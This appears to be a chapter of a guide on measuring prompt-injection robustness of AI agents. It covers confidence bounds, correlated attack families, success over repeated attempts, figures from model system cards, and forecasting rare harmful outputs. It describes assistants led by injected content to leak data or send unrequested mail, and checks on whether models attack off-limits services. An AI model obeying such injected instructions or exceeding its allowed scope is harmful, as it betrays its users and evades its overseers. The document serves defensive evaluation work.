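The email assistant passes if it leaks nothing in 150 sealed cases and sends unrequested mail in at most three of another 150. At best, a pass supports the claim that the assistant leaks in under 2% of such cases and sends unrequested mail in under about 5%.

The same calculation applies to published results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and no attack succeeded. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%, which is a good result but doesn't prove immunity.

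The bound also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. When testers wrote new attacks in the AgentDojo experiment, the jump from 11% to 81% was too large for any confidence interval around 11% to cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that, although the model never attacked either of two planted services that were off limits in a test, this result doesn't establish that it would respect every limit in real use.

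### Near-duplicates and the design effect

Attacks in a test set are seldom independent. Many are rewordings of one idea, and an assistant that resists one rewording will probably resist the next. If the set consists of families of *m* attacks each, and the outcomes within a family have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r \qquad\qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

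A correlation of 0 means that the outcome of one attack gives no information about the others in its family, and 1 means that they all succeed or all fail. If the correlation is 0.5 and 10% of attacks succeed overall, an attack has a 55% chance of success once another in its family has succeeded.

If a test set has 1,000 attacks in 50 families of 20, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The set then carries about as much information as 95 independent attacks. If 10% of the attacks succeed, the margin of error is about six percentage points, compared with two for 1,000 independent attacks. If none succeed, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3% instead of 0.3%.

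Writing more variants per family hardly helps. With 40 attacks per family, the set doubles to 2,000 but is worth only 98 independent attacks, and no number of variants could raise that above 100. Keeping the total at 1,000 but dividing it into 100 families of ten raises the effective number to 182. Help Net Security warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over, and these figures show the statistical effect of such repetition.

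The tester has to estimate the correlation from a test in which some attacks succeeded, such as a test of an earlier version of the system, because a test in which every attack failed gives no information about it. The tester also has to decide which attack families the result should cover. The email assistant's 150 sealed cases for each goal use only five attack families, with 30 cases in each. With a correlation of just 0.2, they are worth about 22 independent cases, and the upper bound on the leak rate after no leaks is about 13% instead of 2%. The 13% bound applies to a claim about new families of attack. For a claim about these five families alone, the tester can leave out the correction for families, though cases that share a task or a mailbox may still be correlated.

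### Repeated attempts

All these figures treat each case as a single success or failure, but an attacker can often try again. If every case has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts succeed in 63% of cases. If half the cases have a 2% chance and the other half none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only 43% of cases. In general, with *N* cases and a chance $p_i$ for case *i*, the expected share of cases in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

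$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

Each row of this table has the same average success rate for a single attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every case | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% in half the cases, none in the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 10% in a tenth of the cases, none in the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
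| Certain in one case in 100, none in the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If attempts are independent, the success rate over many attempts is highest for a given average when every case carries the same risk. A reader who knows only the average can therefore calculate the maximum success rate, but not the actual one.

The rows also call for different fixes. In the last row, the developer can look for what is wrong with the single bad case. In the first row, any case may fail at any time, so there is no particular case to fix. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that fail at ordinary tasks. It reports running each task five times and recommends that evaluators publish how much the results vary from run to run within each task.

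Testers should therefore record the number of attempts and successes for each case. If a case had *n* attempts and *s* of them succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, for any *k* up to *n*, is

$$1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if two of 20 attempts succeeded, the chance of at least one success in five is about 45%. The tester averages these figures over all cases. Estimating the chance of success for more than *n* attempts requires guesswork, since a case in which ten attempts all failed could still have a success rate of up to 26% per attempt.

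The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, and whether they are depends on what counts as an attempt. Resending the same text doesn't help the attacker if the model always gives the same answer to it. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formulas predict, and one whose account is blocked after three failures can't make a fourth attempt.

### What recent system cards report

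AI developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic and OpenAI both now report prompt-injection results for more than one attempt. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the figures for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026). Figures for two older models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from the technology news site VentureBeat. The last column gives the rate the formula predicts if every case carries the same risk.

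| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts | If all cases were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

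The measured rate is below the prediction in every row, so the cases probably differ in risk. CAISI's 2025 result fits this pattern, since 25 attempts raised the success rate only from 57% to 80%. For Opus 4.5, ten attempts would hardly have revealed the difference between the measured and predicted rates, but after 100 attempts, attacks had still failed in more than a third of the cases.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario. This isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% because the tests were different. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026, while the Japanese site TechFeed reports that Anthropic used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appears in both cards, with a success rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Scaling Astra's figure down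 in the same proportion would give about 6%, three times Opus 5's rate, but there is no reason to expect the same proportion to hold for every model.

OpenAI also publishes an average success rate per attack from its own tests, in which a program called GPT-Red writes the injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and warns that this is a share of attempts, not the probability of a breach in real use. Astra's average is 0.21%. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed in at most 3.1% of cases. This is well below the 8.5% in Gray Swan's test, so Gray Swan's attacks probably work better against Astra than OpenAI's own do. This may be because OpenAI also trains its models with GPT-Red.

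Results also depend on what the agent is doing. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Both percentages would fit a set of only 14 scenarios, in which case attacks would have succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and eight with them, a difference of three.

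The kind of attacker may matter just as much. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attack program succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The same model's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.5%. Opus 4.8 had worse coding results than Opus 4.6, more likely because the test was harder than because the model was less secure.

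Anthropic describes a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1 from September, as its most robust so far on the benchmark used for Opus 5. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. The second-best model, at 2.5%, may be just as secure as the first. Using the same test for every model makes the large gaps easier to trust. But Gray Swan also supplied the attacks for both system cards, so all three sets of results could leave out a method that its competitions have missed.

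### The items in the test and the population behind them

A success rate can describe the cases in the test or all the cases that might have been in it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates are usually close, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder.

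The distinction applies to attacks too. Suppose a tester has 100 independent cases. In half of them an attack succeeds 20% of the time, and in the rest it never does, so the average is 10%. With *N* cases and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the measured single-attempt rate is

$$\frac{B}{N} + \frac{W}{Nk}$$

where *B* is the variance of the success chance between cases, here 0.01, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same case, here 0.08. For a claim about these 100 cases alone, the first term disappears.

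| Attempts per case | Margin of error, these 100 cases | Margin of error, all similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |

Increasing the attempts per case from ten to 100 makes the result for those cases much more precise but does little to show how the model would handle other cases. For that, the tester needs more cases. According to NIST's announcement *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy, which covers only the tested cases, but not in generalized accuracy, which also covers similar untested ones. A buyer who expects new attacks should look at generalized accuracy.

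NIST also shows how to get more out of the same data with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model *i* answers question *j* correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty $b_j$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j$$

A mixed model treats the difficulties of the test questions as draws from a bell curve. In a security test, resisting an attack takes the place of answering correctly, and the attack's strength takes the place of the question's difficulty. Keller and colleagues tried mixed models on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower confidence intervals.

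The method also shows how similar average scores can arise differently. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of table-reasoning tasks and a set of logical-fallacy tasks. The models were more consistent when they repeated the same table question than when they repeated the same fallacy question, but their scores varied more across the table questions. The estimated difficulties can also help identify faulty questions. On a science benchmark, they had little relation to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned.

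These benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, so the narrower intervals may not carry over to attacks. A bell curve may poorly describe a set in which most attacks are useless and a few nearly always work. And if no attack succeeds against a model, the data give only a lower bound on its resistance.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer whose model will answer millions of requests can't test it that many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from a small test. Even when a reply looks safe, a tester can learn from it by measuring how likely the same input was to produce an unsafe one. They call this probability the input's *elicitation probability*. It may be one in a million for most inputs but much higher for a few, which account for much of the risk.

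The forecast extends the pattern among the riskiest inputs in the test. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of inputs that reach it. If *Q(n)* is the score that one input in *n* exceeds, the line is

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

For instance, suppose that one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in inputs has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, the riskiest input in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

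From these forecasts the researchers also estimate the chance that at least one of *n* different inputs, each sent once, produces the behaviour:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This chance can be high even if no single input is dangerous. With 10,000 inputs at 0.01% each, it is 63%.

To test the method, they generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely four old versions of Claude were to give one specific harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to produce that answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated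 the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these experiments relied on exact probabilities from inside the model. An outside assessor would have to send each input many times, as the researchers did in a smaller test with 10,000 inputs and at least 100 replies to each. Their predictions of when the riskiest input would produce the behaviour in more than half of its replies were correct 75% of the time. But the test took at least a million replies, which they checked only for a keyword. If a language model judged the replies instead and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, every safe input would seem to have an elicitation probability of 5%, which would make the forecast useless.

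The method also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt. It is better suited to estimating how often a known kind of request will get through at scale than to ruling out a new kind of attack.

### When to retest and when to retire a set

A changed system needs a new test, but a firm that rents a model over the internet may not hear of every change, since a supplier can update a model without renaming it. OpenAI notes in its card that comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. Running a static set on a schedule, say every week, takes little effort and can reveal unannounced changes. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests on new models and also uses attack programs to search for new ones.

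Small changes in the success rate are hard to detect. A tester who uses different cases before and after an update needs about 1,100 independent cases each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Using the same cases usually takes fewer, because the tester can look at the cases whose results changed. If the update made no difference, each changed case would be equally likely to have improved or worsened. If five cases changed, all five would be worse by chance only once in 32 times, which is enough reason to investigate.

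A test set stops being useful for comparing models when nearly all its attacks fail against every model. For this reason, OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests and, according to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced an earlier benchmark with the one it used for Opus 5. Testers should also remove a set from the final assessment if its items leak, or if new attacks written to the same specification succeed much more often than those in the set. A retired set can still serve as a regression test.

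Before switching to a new test set, the tester should run the old and new sets on the same version of the system. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher attack success rate next year comes from a weaker system or from stronger attacks.

### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret an attack success rate only if the report also gives

- the exact version of the system, its tools, which safeguards were on, and the date;
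- the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and whether the attacks were static or adaptive;
- what counts as a case and as an attempt, with the number of cases, attack families and attempts per case;
- the oracle, with its measured error rates and any cases the tester left out;
- the success rate for one attempt and for the full number, with the counts for each case;
- a confidence interval, and whether it covers only these cases or similar ones too;
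- the worst attack family and the most serious single outcome;
- the results on benign controls, and how many user tasks the system completed under attack.

For the email assistant, the part about unrequested mail might read: "We ran 150 sealed cases of static attacks, from five families, ten times each. The attack succeeded at least once in three cases (2%) and in 12 of the 1,500 runs (0.8%). If the cases are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of cases with a success is 5.1%. All three successful cases used attachments." The assistant passed this part of the test, but only 30 of the cases used attachments, so an attacker who always used them would have succeeded at least once in 10% of cases.
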